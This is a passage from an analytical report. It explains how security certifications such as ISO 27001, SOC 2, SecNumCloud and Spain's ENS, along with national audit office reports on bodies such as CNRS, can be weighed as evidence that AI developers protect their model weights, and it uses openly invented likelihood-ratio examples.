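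Mistral AI's *Do you have SOC2 or ISO27001 certification* says that the company itself complies with SOC 2 Type II, ISO 27001 and ISO 27701, the privacy extension to ISO 27001, and offers the documents on request. "Complies with" is a weaker claim than "holds a certificate", since a company can follow a standard without hiring a certifier. The offer of documents suggests that Mistral does hold certificates, and anyone who needs to be sure can ask for the certificate and check the legal name on it.

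### What the developers hold

| Developer | ISO 27001 | SOC 2 | What the public scope covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | None found that is current; a 2022 listing for G42 Cloud | None found | Unknown |
| SK Telecom | Not searched | Not searched | Not searched |
| Technology Innovation Institute | Not searched | Not searched | Not searched |
| Anthropic | Yes, 2022 edition | Types I and II | Commercial products |
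| OpenAI | Yes, 2022 edition | Type II, to June 2026 | API and business versions of ChatGPT |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Cloud and Workspace services, including the Gemini app |

"Not searched" has no bearing on a developer's security, while "none found" is weak evidence whose strength depends on how likely the search was to find an existing certificate. Suppose an assessor thinks it 70% likely that G42's cloud business holds a current certificate, and that a search would miss an existing one 40% of the time. A failed search then has a likelihood ratio of 0.4, which lowers the odds from 7:3 to 2.8:3 and the probability to about 48%.

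Such evidence goes out of date quickly. Cloud Security Alliance's *G42 Cloud* (2022) lists a certification for G42 Cloud Technology LLC that builds on ISO 27001, last updated in February 2022. An ordinary three-year certificate from that time would have run out by early 2025. G42 has since merged G42 Cloud with two other group companies, Inception and Injazat, to form Core42, so a current certificate may be under a different name. Presight (2024), an Abu Dhabi analytics company, announced nine ISO certifications, including one for information security. To credit these to G42, an assessor would have to establish both the corporate link and that Presight's systems hold Jais weights.

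The commercial laboratories publish more. OpenAI's trust portal describes an ISO 27001 certificate for the API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), a matrix dated 28 July, lists more products under the same standard, including the coding assistant Codex and a version of ChatGPT for healthcare. OpenAI may have widened the scope after it wrote the portal description, or it may regard the newer products as variants of the old ones. The certificate itself would show which explanation is correct. Neither the portal description nor the matrix mentions a training cluster, research storage or model weights.

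OpenAI's *Security & privacy* mentions "models" under ISO 42001, a newer standard for managing AI systems. That standard covers how an organisation governs the development and use of AI, including risks to users and society, so an assessor shouldn't read it as certifying that model weights are kept secret.

Anthropic lists ISO 27001:2022 and SOC 2 Types I and II in an article about its commercial products, and supplies copies through its trust portal. *TX RAMP Level 2 Certification Claude*, from the reseller Carahsoft, describes Anthropic's SOC 2 Type II as an assessment of the production environment, where the company runs its models for customers. For ISO 42001, Anthropic also names the certifier, Schellman, and the American body that accredits it. These public descriptions do not mention training systems either, although the full scope sentence might.

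Google's case has the most documentation, but the same limitation. The July 2026 list by Google Cloud (2026) covers well over a hundred services, including the Gemini app and the company's platform for building AI agents. It lists what Google sells, so the absence of Google DeepMind is expected. An earlier edition by Google Cloud (2025) included a service called "AI Platform Training and Prediction", but this was for customers who train their own models on Google's machines. The expired 2024 certificate limited its scope to enterprise customers. A newer certificate, 2012-001b, runs until 14 May 2027, according to a French health-hosting certificate published by Google Cloud (2025).

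Scopes that cover services are still relevant to weights because a server has to load a model to answer a customer's question. A production environment therefore contains at least one working copy of every model on sale. Controls on who can log in to those servers protect that copy, but not an unreleased checkpoint on a research cluster, unless the same accounts and networks serve both. OpenAI says that cloud providers run the infrastructure behind its products, so the physical protection of the deployed weights depends on those providers, and the assessor would need to read their certificates too.

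None of these public scopes mentions a training cluster or model weights. A state-backed developer with no certificate is therefore closer to the commercial laboratories than the table suggests, at least for claims about unreleased weights. The difference is much larger for claims about models a company already sells.

### Whether certified organisations suffer fewer breaches

The obvious way to find out what a certificate is worth is to compare the breach rates of organisations with and without one. That comparison can easily give the wrong answer. Large companies are more likely to seek certification and also attract more attackers. Imagine 1,000 large and 1,000 small companies, and suppose that certification reduces breaches in both groups:

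| Group | Certified | Breached | Uncertified | Breached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 600 | 48 (8%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
| Small | 100 | 2 (2%) | 900 | 27 (3%) |
| All | 700 | 50 (7.1%) | 1,300 | 67 (5.2%) |

In these invented figures, certified companies look worse overall, even though they have fewer breaches than uncertified companies of the same size. Bias can also make certification look more effective than it is. Careful companies may be both more willing to pay for certification and harder to break into, so a certificate could indicate good security without having caused any of it. An assessor could still use it as a proxy, which only has to correlate with security posture. But that correlation would not be enough for a government deciding whether to make certification compulsory, because careless companies would then get certificates too.

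Differences in detection distort the figures further, because an organisation that keeps logs and practises incident reporting will discover breaches that a careless one never notices. A company may also seek its first certificate because it has just had a breach. A convincing study would follow the same organisations before and after certification, compare them with similar ones that certified later, and count only breaches of systems within the certified scope. Even then, most of the breaches counted would be thefts of customer records. Publicly confirmed thefts of model weights are too rare for such a study to measure directly how certification affects them.

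### How far a certificate moves an estimate

The likelihood ratios below are judgements, not measured effects, and a sound study of the kind just described would be a reason to change them. They depend mostly on whether the certificate or report covers the systems in the claim and on how capable the attacker is.

The first claim is that a developer's customer-facing servers would resist an OC2 attacker, meaning one capable person with a few weeks and $10,000. Many attacks at this level exploit unpatched software, reused passwords and forgotten accounts, which an ISO 27001 audit is reasonably good at finding. If 80% of developers whose servers would resist such an attacker hold a certificate with the right scope, compared with 40% of other developers, the likelihood ratio is 2. A certificate would then raise an initial probability of 50% to about 67%.

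A certificate that covers only the customer service is evidence of little more than general competence when the claim is that the same developer's unreleased checkpoints would resist an OC3 attacker, such as a crime syndicate or an employee with access. If 90% of developers that would resist such an attacker hold a certificate like this, and 75% of those that wouldn't also hold one, the ratio is 1.2, and an initial estimate of 20% rises to 23%. At OC4, the attacker is a leading state's intelligence service. A developer that can stop such a service could almost certainly pass an ISO audit, but so could a great many that can't. Shares of 90% and 85% would give a ratio of about 1.06, which would hardly change an estimate of 5%.

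A SOC 2 Type II report adds evidence to an ISO 27001 certificate because its auditor tests controls over time, but the two overlap heavily. The same staff often give the same records to both auditors. If each had a likelihood ratio of 2 by itself, the report might have a ratio of only 1.3 once the assessor knows about the certificate. The combined ratio would then be 2.6, which would raise a 50% estimate to about 72%. Treating the two as independent would give a ratio of 4 and an estimate of 80%.

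A company that sells an API to banks would normally have a certificate, so the lack of one should noticeably lower the estimate of its security. Its absence is much weaker evidence about a research centre with few corporate buyers, which may have good administrators but no certificate.

For most developers, the easiest way to improve the estimate is to email and ask whether the certified scope includes the storage that holds unreleased weights. The assessor can also request the scope sentence, the list of sites and the statement of applicability. A "yes" with documents would justify a ratio nearer 2 than 1.2 for an OC2 claim about those checkpoints. It would raise the ratio much less for an OC4 claim, for which the assessor would want to know what attacker the developer assumed in its risk assessment.

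## Reading government security certifications such as SecNumCloud

ISO 27001 lets each organisation decide how strong its controls should be. Some government schemes set a minimum instead, and a few also exclude providers that a foreign government could compel to hand over data. The two schemes most useful for assessing European state-backed developers are SecNumCloud in France and the Esquema Nacional de Seguridad (ENS) in Spain. SecNumCloud applies to a named cloud service, and ENS to the information systems of public bodies and their suppliers. Neither certifies an AI developer as such, so each is relevant to model weights only if the weights are on a system it covers.

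### What SecNumCloud requires

ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, awards the SecNumCloud qualification. Its rules for version 3.2, *Prestataires de services d'informatique en nuage (SecNumCloud)* (2022), follow the layout of the ISO 27001 annex but add many requirements. A provider chooses which kinds of service to submit, from rented machines on which the customer runs its own operating system to finished software that the provider runs almost entirely. Those services must meet every requirement that applies to them, whereas ISO 27001 lets a provider leave one out if it gives a reason.

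Many of the technical requirements concern the provider's administrators, whose accounts would be especially valuable to an attacker. Administrators must log in with more than one factor, from machines they use for nothing else, through interfaces that no public network can reach. The provider must encrypt stored data so that someone who steals a disk, or the next customer to use it, cannot read the data. It must keep logs for at least six months, deal with alarms at least daily and put sensors on the links to outside networks. Entry to the server rooms requires two factors, such as a badge and a PIN.

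The provider must check the background of everyone who helps deliver the service, and run stricter checks on administrators who could switch off the logs or raise their own privileges. ANSSI leaves the details to the provider, so these checks may fall well short of a government security clearance. Support staff may see a customer's data only with the customer's explicit consent. If they connect from outside the European Union, someone who has passed the stricter checks must supervise them in real time.

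Version 3.2 also added most of SecNumCloud's protections against non-European law. An American company, for example, may have to give American authorities data it stores in Europe. ANSSI therefore requires the provider to have its registered office, central administration and main establishment in the EU, and to store and process customers' data there. A single shareholder from outside the EU may hold no more than 24% of the capital or votes, and all such shareholders together no more than 39%. They may not have a veto or appoint most of the board. A non-European supplier may contribute to the service only if it has no technical means of accessing customers' data.

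SecNumCloud's legal rules deal with formal demands from governments outside the EU. They do not stop French authorities from making demands under French law, which may be the greater concern if the French state backs the developer. They also do not stop a foreign intelligence service from breaking in.

ANSSI aims the scheme at data whose compromise would have a "significant" consequence for the customer. In a brochure, it promises robustness against the most common cyberattacks, which is closer to OC2 than to OC4. ANSSI also warns that the rules give customers no strong technical guarantee against access by the provider, only contractual commitments. Customers who want more protection must encrypt their data with keys they control. This would protect a checkpoint in storage, but a processor has to decrypt the weights to train or run the model. Without confidential computing, a dishonest administrator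 might be able to copy the weights while they are decrypted.

### How a service qualifies

Before the formal evaluation, the provider hires an officially qualified security auditor to try to break into the administration interfaces it offers to customers. For most kinds of service, the auditor also examines the configuration. An evaluator then reports on whether the service meets the requirements, and ANSSI decides whether to qualify it. A qualified auditor must return at least once a year, and again after any major change. If the service loses its qualification, customers can leave without penalty.

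SecNumCloud testing is more demanding than an ISO 27001 audit, which need not include an attempted break-in. But it is narrower than the test by an elite outside team that RAND expects at SL3, because SecNumCloud testers mainly attack exposed interfaces and the yearly configuration audit covers only a sample of the equipment.

The qualification decision is a short document that an assessor can check much like an ISO certificate. ANSSI's *Décision de qualification d'un service* (2025), dated 17 December, qualifies "Cloud de confiance S3NS", supplied by Thales Cloud Sécurisé, for three years. It covers infrastructure, platform and container services, but not finished software.

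S3NS is a joint venture between Google and the French defence and electronics company Thales. According to Thales' *S3NS receives SecNumCloud qualification*, Google supplies the technology and S3NS runs it. If ANSSI applied its ownership rule, Google can hold no more than 24% of the company. Each Google update first goes to a quarantine environment with no customer data, where S3NS analyses the code, compares its behaviour with the previous version and decides whether to install it. S3NS updates about five million components a year, so it has to automate most of these checks. A skilled attacker inside Google's update process might still get malicious code past them.

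Thales calls the offering PREMI3NS, a name that does not appear in ANSSI's decision, so a customer should confirm that the service in its contract is the qualified one. Thales also says it will add managed AI services later. The December decision might not cover a developer's use of those services, even though the provider is qualified.

The French provider OVHcloud has 46 data centres, but Compare the Cloud's *OVHcloud Earns France's Top Security Certification for Its Public Cloud Platform* lists only three services with SecNumCloud qualification: SNC Cloud Platform, Bare Metal Pod and Hosted Private Cloud. A developer that keeps its checkpoints on an ordinary OVHcloud server can't claim the qualification for them. The custody map should therefore name the service as well as the company.

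Customers can also expose their own files on a qualified service. On rented infrastructure, the developer still controls the operating system, the applications and many of the accounts. If one of its engineers reuses a password that has been stolen, the provider's qualification may make no difference. In its official defence advice, *Fiche réflexe Cloud* (2025), France's Direction générale de l'armement recommends a SecNumCloud 3.2 platform, but also tells companies to do their own risk analysis and configure their own filtering and access controls.

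### The decree of April 2026

French law now requires some public bodies to use cloud services that meet the SecNumCloud standard. Article 31 of a 2024 law covers particularly sensitive data that state bodies entrust to private cloud providers. Its implementing decree came into force on 17 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Decree No. 2026-272 on sensitive data protection in cloud services* (2026). In an answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, the government said that cloud services hosting the state's most sensitive data must meet the SecNumCloud criteria. The prime minister repeated this requirement in a February 2026 circular, according to the legal news site Mondaq.

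Sources disagree about who has to comply. Compare the Cloud includes operators of critical infrastructure, while Digital Policy Alert lists state administrations, "operators" and certain public interest groups. An early draft of the decree, the Premier ministre's *Projet de décret relatif à la protection des données stratégiques et sensibles*, refers to operators of the state, which in French administration are public bodies such as universities and research agencies. Compare the Cloud probably misunderstood the term. A public research body that trains models might therefore have to comply, but a private developer such as Mistral would not.

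Even then, the decree would apply to the research body's weights only if they counted as particularly sensitive data and were on a private provider's cloud rather than the body's own cluster. The decree may have more effect on models in use. A ministry that wants to use a private provider's cloud to run a Mistral model on sensitive data needs hosting that meets the criteria, and a working copy of the weights must be there too.

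### Where Mistral keeps its weights

Some of Mistral's unpublished weights appear to be on a SecNumCloud-qualified service. Outscale is the cloud brand of the French software company Dassault Systèmes, whose *OUTSCALE, the first Cloud qualified with SecNumCloud 3.2* reports that Outscale's public cloud services hold the qualification. In November 2025 the companies announced that Outscale was offering Mistral's business assistant and its platform for building AI applications, according to Dassault Systèmes' *A New Era of Sovereign AI* (2025). Deun's *OUTSCALE enriches its offering with Mistral Embed & Mistral Medium* reports that Outscale has also deployed those two models on its qualified infrastructure. The catalogue in Dassault Systèmes' *OUTSCALE EXPERIENCES* includes "close weights" models, which presumably means "closed weights" models, whose files Mistral does not publish.

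These claims all come from the vendor. To confirm them, an assessor would check whether ANSSI's decision names the exact Outscale service that runs the models, because it might not include a newer service with graphics processors. The vendor also claims the qualification only for the underlying cloud, not for Mistral's software. A flaw in that software could expose the weights even if Outscale met all of ANSSI's requirements.

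There is no comparable evidence that Mistral trains on a qualified service. The Outscale announcements concern models that customers use, and Mistral AI's *Mistral Compute* describes training many of the company's models on a platform it built itself. Mistral's unreleased checkpoints are therefore probably not on Outscale. If Mistral asked ANSSI to qualify its own platform, the caps on non-European shareholders would apply to Mistral too.

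The Outscale copy is also one of several, because Mistral AI offers its models through other partners. In the earlier example of four independent custodians, raising one custodian's chance of resisting the attacker from 90% to 99% increases the chance that all four resist from 66% to only about 72%. A host's qualification is therefore good evidence about the security of the copy it holds, but weak evidence about the security of the model as a whole.

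### Spain's ENS and the Barcelona certificate

The ENS rules are in *Real Decreto 311/2022* (2022), a royal decree published in Spain's official gazette, the BOE. An organisation rates the harm a security failure could cause in five dimensions: confidentiality, integrity, traceability (being able to establish who did what), authenticity and availability. Each rating is low if the harm would be limited, medium if serious and high if very serious. The highest rating determines whether the system's category is basic, medium or high, and the ratings and category together determine which security measures apply.

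The Centro Criptológico Nacional, the cybersecurity arm of Spain's intelligence service, issued Barcelona Supercomputing Center's certificate, number ENS-2024/001. According to Centro Criptológico Nacional's *Certificación de conformidad Esquema Nacional de Seguridad* (2024), the supercomputing centre's systems are in the basic category in all five dimensions, with 52 measures. The certificate covers the centre's public supercomputing services, public cloud services, and internal and external IT services.

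Private certifiers can also issue ENS certificates, under rules listed in BSI's *Proceso de certificación de conformidad con el Esquema Nacional de Seguridad*. OCA Instituto de Certificación's *Certificado de conformidad con el Esquema Nacional de Seguridad* (2025) covers INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. Ayesa, a technology group based in Seville, also holds a certificate (Ayesa, 2026), and the Centro Criptológico Nacional (2024) certified RedIRIS, the Spanish academic network.

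| Organisation | Category | Measures | Scope | Renewal or expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barcelona Supercomputing Center | Basic | 52 | Supercomputing, cloud and IT services | 14 June 2026 |
| RedIRIS | Basic | 35 | Services under a special profile of essential requirements | 10 June 2026 |
| INCIBE | Medium | 67 | Incident handling, helpline, publications, security technology and corporate services | 22 October 2027 |
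| Ayesa | High | 73 | Activities and sites listed on later pages | 22 December 2027 |

RedIRIS and Barcelona have the same category but very different numbers of measures, so an assessor should record both the category and the number of measures. The number doesn't fully reflect the difference between categories, because a measure can be stricter at a higher category.

Barcelona's scope is unusually helpful to an assessor because, unlike the public scopes of the commercial laboratories, it probably covers a training cluster. The certificate doesn't name MareNostrum 5, but "public supercomputing services" should include it. The team's own storage and accounts may come under "internal IT services", and the centre could confirm this.

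The certificate was due for renewal on 14 June 2026, but the renewal is unconfirmed. Searches have found no later certificate. Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *Certifications* reports a "basic certification", but that wording dates from November 2025 or earlier, so it doesn't show whether the centre renewed in June. A public centre that has to comply with ENS has good reason to renew. If an assessor thought renewal 85% likely, and expected a search to miss half of all recently renewed certificates, finding nothing would lower the probability to about 74%. Checking the Centro Criptológico Nacional's website, where anyone can verify ENS certificates, is better than relying on such an estimate.

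The category after a renewal is also unknown. The auditor's report is dated 19 May 2024, eight months before the announcement of ALIA. The centre may since have decided that losing or corrupting a model would do more harm than it had assumed, and moved to the medium category.

### What a basic rating means

A basic rating means the Barcelona centre judged that a failure would cause limited harm, and an auditor found that it met the requirements for that level. Two organisations with identical defences could have different categories because one holds more sensitive information, so the rating does not mean the auditor found the centre's defences poor. The decree also lets organisations declare the conformity of basic systems themselves, so the centre did more than it had to by having an outside audit.

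INCIBE's medium rating makes sense for the same reason. Its incident response team handles reports of cyberattacks, and a leak could show criminals which companies are vulnerable. A research centre can also be rated medium. ICDQ's *Certificado de conformidad con el Esquema Nacional de Seguridad* (2026) covers a public cardiovascular research centre in Madrid that may hold medical data.

The rating still affects the defences because it determines how much the auditor has to check. INCIBE had to satisfy an auditor on 15 more measures than Barcelona did. Barcelona may have the extra measures too, but its certificate gives no evidence of them. A basic certificate is therefore evidence of a minimum level of security, and the centre's actual security could be much better.

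A basic rating for confidentiality is reasonable for models that the centre gives away. The same rating for integrity is harder to accept, since tampering is the larger concern for an open model. The centre may have been thinking of ordinary research data when it chose these ratings. INCIBE's certificate refers to a document explaining how INCIBE determined its category. An assessor could ask the Barcelona centre for its equivalent and check whether anyone considered the theft or alteration of a model.

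A basic certificate can raise the estimated probability that a centre would resist an OC2 attacker and lower the probability that it would resist an OC3 attacker. In an invented example, 50% of the public research centres that would resist an OC2 attacker hold a basic certificate, compared with 35% of those that wouldn't. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.4, which raises an initial estimate of 50% to 59%. Centres that would resist an OC3 attacker are more likely to have rated their systems above basic, since few would pay for such defences if they expected only limited harm. In the same example, 30% of these centres hold a basic certificate, compared with 44% of the rest, so the ratio is about 0.68 and an initial estimate of 10% falls to 7%. Both changes should be smaller until someone confirms the renewal.

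### Korea, Germany and the problem of converting grades

South Korea's ISMS-P certifies how an organisation manages information security and personal data, using about 100 criteria. A certificate lasts three years, with yearly checks. Korean law requires large network operators, including SK Telecom, to hold at least the security part, called ISMS. If all of these operators hold the certificate regardless of how careful they are, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the certificate doesn't change the estimate of an operator's security. Losing it, however, would be strong evidence of a problem.

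Germany's C5 is a catalogue of security criteria for cloud services, published by the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI, unrelated to the British certifier of the same name). An independent auditor examines the provider and writes a report, much as for SOC 2. The German government does not issue a decision on each service as ANSSI does. In an answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the French government noted that the German scheme uses a different evaluation system and that C5 is not recognised as equivalent to SecNumCloud.

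Grades do not convert between countries because each scheme measures something different. An ENS category depends on the harm an organisation expects, SecNumCloud requires a provider to meet a fixed list of criteria, including some on shareholdings, and C5 produces an auditor's report. A German subsidiary of an American company might have an excellent C5 report and still fail SecNumCloud on ownership alone, however well it protects its servers. OVHcloud plans to take its qualified platform to Italy, Germany and Poland, where Compare the Cloud reports that it will follow each country's own framework.

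### The schemes against RAND's controls

Comparing individual requirements is safer than comparing grades. None of the three schemes in the table below was written for model weights, so assessors are comparing general rules on data with RAND's specific controls. SecNumCloud comes closest to RAND's levels. It includes much of what SL2 requires and some protection against insiders at the cloud provider, but the developer's own staff are mostly outside its scope.

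Outbound traffic is the largest gap. ANSSI requires the provider to be able to inspect and remove data leaving its technical infrastructure, such as billing records and incident logs. That could stop customer data from leaking through the provider's own channels, but it does not limit how fast a customer's servers can send files. A thief with a developer's password could copy an 81-gigabyte ALIA checkpoint over a one-gigabit-per-second link in about 11 minutes, compared with nine days under a limit of 100 kilobytes per second.

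| Subject | RAND, SL2 to SL4 | ISO 27001 | SecNumCloud 3.2 | ENS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight copies | SL2: servers only, with managed encryption keys. SL3: access through an interface that makes copying hard. SL4: isolated storage | Access and encryption controls, at a strength the organisation chooses | Encrypted storage and separation between customers; no limit on copies the customer makes | General access and data protection measures, depending on category |
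| Insiders | SL2: outside the threat model. SL3: insider threat programme. SL4: vetting of investors and others with influence | Staff screening, at a depth the organisation chooses | Stricter checks on powerful administrators, supervised remote support and ownership caps; developer's staff mostly outside scope | General staff measures, depending on category |
| Hardware | SL2 and SL3: mainly software protection. SL4: hardware limits on outgoing data, and confidential computing where available | Physical and equipment controls; no confidential computing required | Two-factor entry to server rooms and dedicated machines for administrators; no confidential computing required | Physical protection of rooms and equipment; no confidential computing required |
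| Outbound traffic | SL2: logs of sensitive interactions. SL4: hardware limit on the rate | Monitoring and leak prevention, if the organisation applies them; no fixed limit on the rate | Sensors on outside links and inspection of the provider's own outgoing data; no limit on the rate | Network protection and monitoring, depending on category; no fixed limit on the rate |

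## Using national audit office reports

A national audit office is an independent state body that examines public spending and public organisations. It decides whom to examine, and its auditors can demand documents and publish findings that the audited body did not choose. By contrast, an organisation applies for its own security certificate and usually decides which systems to submit. If a state-backed developer is a public body, or trains its models on a public computer, an audit report may be the most detailed criticism of its security that an outsider can read.

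### Why commercial laboratories have no close equivalent

Audit offices get their access to documents from the law. Britain's National Audit Act 1983 entitles the head of the National Audit Office to see the documents he reasonably needs for an examination, and French law gives similar powers to the national audit office, the Cour des comptes. The National Audit Office's *Government cyber resilience* (2025) describes the office as independent of government and its head as an officer of the House of Commons. According to the Cour des comptes' *Rapport d'activité 2022*, the French constitution gives the Cour the task of helping Parliament check the government and informing citizens through its public reports. The Cour has published all its reports since January 2023, including nearly 180 in 2024.

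No state auditor routinely reviews how Anthropic or Google DeepMind manages its IT and publishes the findings. Private laboratories have auditors, but each laboratory agrees the scope of the audit with them and decides who may read the results. A regulator can force a company to hand over documents, usually after a complaint or an incident, but may never publish them.

Audit offices mainly examine how well a public body manages its money, staff and projects, and they don't specialise in security. The Cour des comptes' audit of the French national research council devotes about five pages out of a hundred to security.

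### How an audit runs

The auditors first choose a subject within their mandate, often after analysing where the risks are greatest. They then spend months collecting documents, interviewing staff and examining samples. This fieldwork lasted from April to October 2024 for the research council.

The audited body then has a right of reply, called *contradiction* in French. It sees the draft findings and can dispute them or supply missing documents. This makes the final report more reliable, because the body will usually spot factual errors that an outside reader would miss. The body can also add its own claims, so a sentence that begins "the council indicated" is the council's statement, even though it appears in the auditors' report.

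After receiving the replies, the Cour des comptes deliberates and adopts its final observations. It adopted the research council report on 10 February 2025 and published it on 25 March. It adopted *Les enjeux de souveraineté des systèmes d’information civils de l’État* (2025) on 11 September and published it on 31 October.

Auditors may remove or blur details that the law protects or that would help an attacker. Readers can't always tell where this has happened. The research council report describes a ransomware attack on an unnamed laboratory. The summary of the British report gives results for departments as a group, and the audit covered only systems classified as "official", which excludes anything secret. If a report doesn't mention a system, the auditors may still have examined it.

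The audit office, parliament or both may follow up on a report. French law requires the Cour des comptes to publish a report each year on what became of its recommendations. The Cour's *Rapport annuel sur le suivi des recommandations des juridictions financières* includes eleven inquiries from 2024 that returned to earlier audits. Nearly 180 reports were published that year, so most audited bodies probably don't get a follow-up inquiry soon. In Britain, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee held a hearing after the National Audit Office's report, according to Computer Weekly. On 17 March 2026, a French parliamentary inquiry questioned three members of the Cour about the sovereignty report, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 4* (2026).

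### The French research council

The research council, CNRS, had 34,289 staff and 1,130 research units in 2023, 842 of them run jointly with universities and other institutions. It matters for AI because its IDRIS computing centre at Orsay operates Jean Zay, a supercomputer financed by the national computing agency GENCI. In a presentation on the council's digital infrastructure, Veynante (2025) describes IDRIS as a resource centre for AI research. Anyone who trains a model on Jean Zay stores weights there at least for a time, so the custody map should include CNRS.

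The Cour des comptes' *Le Centre national de la recherche scientifique (CNRS)* (2025) reaches very different conclusions about two parts of the organisation. The auditors judged that the central IT department had the systems it runs broadly under control. The department had listed more than 200 of them and knew many of their weaknesses. Ten years earlier, the Cour had found that staff were losing laptops that lacked encryption or strong passwords. The main remaining problem was disaster recovery. For example, the backup plan for the login system would let people log in but wouldn't let anyone manage accounts and access rights.

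The regional offices and research units were much worse. CNRS had no complete list of the software and platforms they used, and its IT department could only estimate that there were more than 200 further applications. Without an inventory, CNRS had not been able to carry out a proper risk analysis. Joint units must follow the security rules of each parent institution, and those rules don't match. The more than 850 security officers in CNRS units are supposed to report to their unit head each year, but the auditors found that some did not. Some units lacked the skills to manage security and left it to their hosting companies, whose decisions they could not evaluate.

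The Cour describes two attacks in 2022. In one, ransomware hit a joint unit that had no backups and also provided IT services to about half a dozen others. Rebuilding cost more than €60,000, the most important services took over three months to restore, and some data was lost for good. Nobody counted the losses precisely. In the other, attackers stole identities from the directory of a partner university. The attack affected more than fifty joint units and shut down the IT system completely for over a week, while the parent institutions argued about how to respond. The Cour could not rule out that the attackers had copied scientific data.

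The second attack is more relevant to model weights, since a thief who can log in as a researcher may not need to break into anything else. The security chapter doesn't show whether those identities would have worked on Jean Zay, and it doesn't mention Jean Zay, IDRIS or AI models. The three research units in the auditors' sample work on pharmacology, mathematics and environmental geoscience.

### British government systems

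The British audit covered ministries and their agencies, which the National Audit Office calls "departments". It relied largely on data from GovAssure, a government scheme introduced in April 2023. Before then, departments assessed themselves against minimum standards. The Cabinet Office estimated from these self-assessments that 25% of government organisations met the standards in 2022, but the National Audit Office considered the data limited and subjective.

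Under GovAssure, 35 departments assessed 72 systems they had identified as critical, and independent reviewers checked 58 of them. Several basic controls were weak across departments, including inventories of equipment and software, monitoring for intruders, and planning the response to an attack. The Cabinet Office told ministers that the risk to government was "extremely high". The auditors also found that many security posts were vacant.

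GovAssure excluded "legacy" systems, which are outdated but still in use and may be the weakest, because many of its recommended controls would not apply to them. Departments reported at least 228 legacy systems and rated 63 of them as high risk. In March 2024, departments had no fully funded plan to fix 120 of the 228.

Summaries of an audit can be less careful than the audit itself. The National Audit Office's press release *Cyber threat to UK government is severe and advancing quickly* states that 58 critical systems "had significant gaps", which a reader could take to mean all 58. The report's own summary says only that the scheme found significant gaps in departments' resilience.

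The audit excluded local government, public corporations and businesses, so it would provide almost no evidence about a developer set up as a company, even one that the state owned outright. It would be useful evidence if a British ministry held an unpublished model on its own servers.

### Sovereignty, AI strategy and research procurement

Other audits have relevant-sounding titles but were not designed to assess how well anyone protects model weights. The sovereignty report covers the French state's civil IT. According to AASSDN's *Souveraineté* (2025), the Cour criticised underused government clouds, dependence on American technology companies and the lack of an overall strategy. The article, by an association of former members of France's defence intelligence services, attacks the government's digital policy, so an assessor should check each point in the report before using it. Even if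 the article's summary is accurate, dependence on American suppliers doesn't show whether a ministry running a Mistral model could keep out an intruder.

The summary of the Cour des comptes (2025) report on France's national AI strategy includes a chart that measures the strategy against the recommendations that the mathematician and politician Cédric Villani made in March 2018. The chart groups the recommendations under data policy, research, work and employment, ecology, ethics, and inclusion and diversity. It has no heading for security, so a developer could score well on it and still leave its weights unprotected.

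The Cour des comptes' *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025) may discuss security outside its summary. The table of contents includes a part on generative AI, energy efficiency and "trust", a word that French officials sometimes use for security as well as ethics. An assessor should search the full report, not just the summary, for *poids* (weights), *sécurité* and *cyber*, because the Cour states that only the full report binds it. If the search finds nothing about weights, the assessor should record "not examined". That result would reflect the auditors' priorities and would not change the estimate of any particular laboratory's security.

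Switzerland has a similar gap. Its two federal institutes of technology, ETH Zurich and EPFL, developed the open Apertus language models with the national supercomputing centre. The Swiss Federal Audit Office's *Horizontal audit of procurements in research* (2024) examines how these two institutes and four other research institutes in the same federal group, the ETH domain, buy goods and services. Searches have found no published audit of the domain's IT security. A more recent audit by the same office examined whether the government's Federal Information Security Unit was able to do its job, but that unit is responsible for the federal administration's information, so the audit provides little evidence about the security of a university cluster.

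### Applying a report to a claim

An assessor might be evaluating the claim that unreleased checkpoints on Jean Zay would resist an OC2 attacker in November 2026. The assessor first matches the audited systems to those on the custody map. CNRS operates two large data centres. Jean Zay is in one, and Veynante's presentation shows that the central IT department's systems are hosted in the other, near Lyon. The Cour's favourable findings about central IT therefore can't be assumed to apply to Jean Zay. Its unfavourable findings about research units don't fit well either, because a national computing centre has specialist staff that a pharmacology laboratory lacks. A likelihood ratio of 0.9 would be reasonable and would lower an initial estimate of 50% to about 47%.

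The match is much closer if a researcher copies a checkpoint from Jean Zay to a server in their own laboratory. If auditors would report problems this serious at 25% of research bodies whose laboratories would mostly resist an OC2 attacker, and at 75% of those whose laboratories mostly would not, the likelihood ratio is one third. A 50% estimate that the laboratory's copy would resist such an attacker then falls to 25%. These percentages are invented, but the difference between the two results comes from the custody map and would remain with other plausible numbers.

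The evidence dates from the fieldwork, which at CNRS ended about two years before the date in the claim, though some passages may be newer. The Cour's conclusion on IT says CNRS still has to move the head of information security out of the IT department. An earlier page records that the board changed this arrangement on 20 December 2024, after the fieldwork ended. An assessor who read only the conclusion would report a fault that CNRS had apparently already dealt with.

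The assessor also needs to work out how the auditors know what they report. A control that someone tested deserves more weight than one that a manager only described, and the same chapter can contain both.

| Point in the CNRS report | Basis | How far to rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfactory management of access and changes in HR and finance software | Work by the council's own financial auditors in 2023 | Well supported, but only for that software |
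| Missing annual reports from unit security officers | The Cour's own checks | Good for the units it visited, weaker for the rest |
| More than 200 applications outside central IT | An estimate by the IT department | Good evidence that no inventory exists, poor evidence of the number |
| Work under way on the security recommendation | The council's reply to the draft | A claim by an interested party |

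The chapter describes no attempt to break into any system. Without such an attempt, auditors can still discover that a laboratory has no backups, but they might miss a badly configured server at a laboratory with good paperwork. Audit reports are therefore better evidence of neglect than of working defences.

The last step is to look for a follow-up. The Cour recommended that CNRS list all its systems, map the risks and set common technical and security rules by 2025. CNRS replied that it had started. Whether it finished is unconfirmed, and experience elsewhere is only a rough guide. The Swiss Federal Audit Office's *Nachprüfung der Umsetzung wesentlicher Empfehlungen* (2026) reports that two federal IT bodies had fully carried out nine of the twelve recommendations made to them between 2016 and 2022. Central IT bodies probably find this easier than CNRS, which has 842 joint units, and there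 were almost ten years to carry out the earliest recommendations. An assessor who thinks CNRS may well have fixed the worst problems could move the ratio for the laboratory's copy from one third to a half, which would raise the estimate from 25% to 33%.

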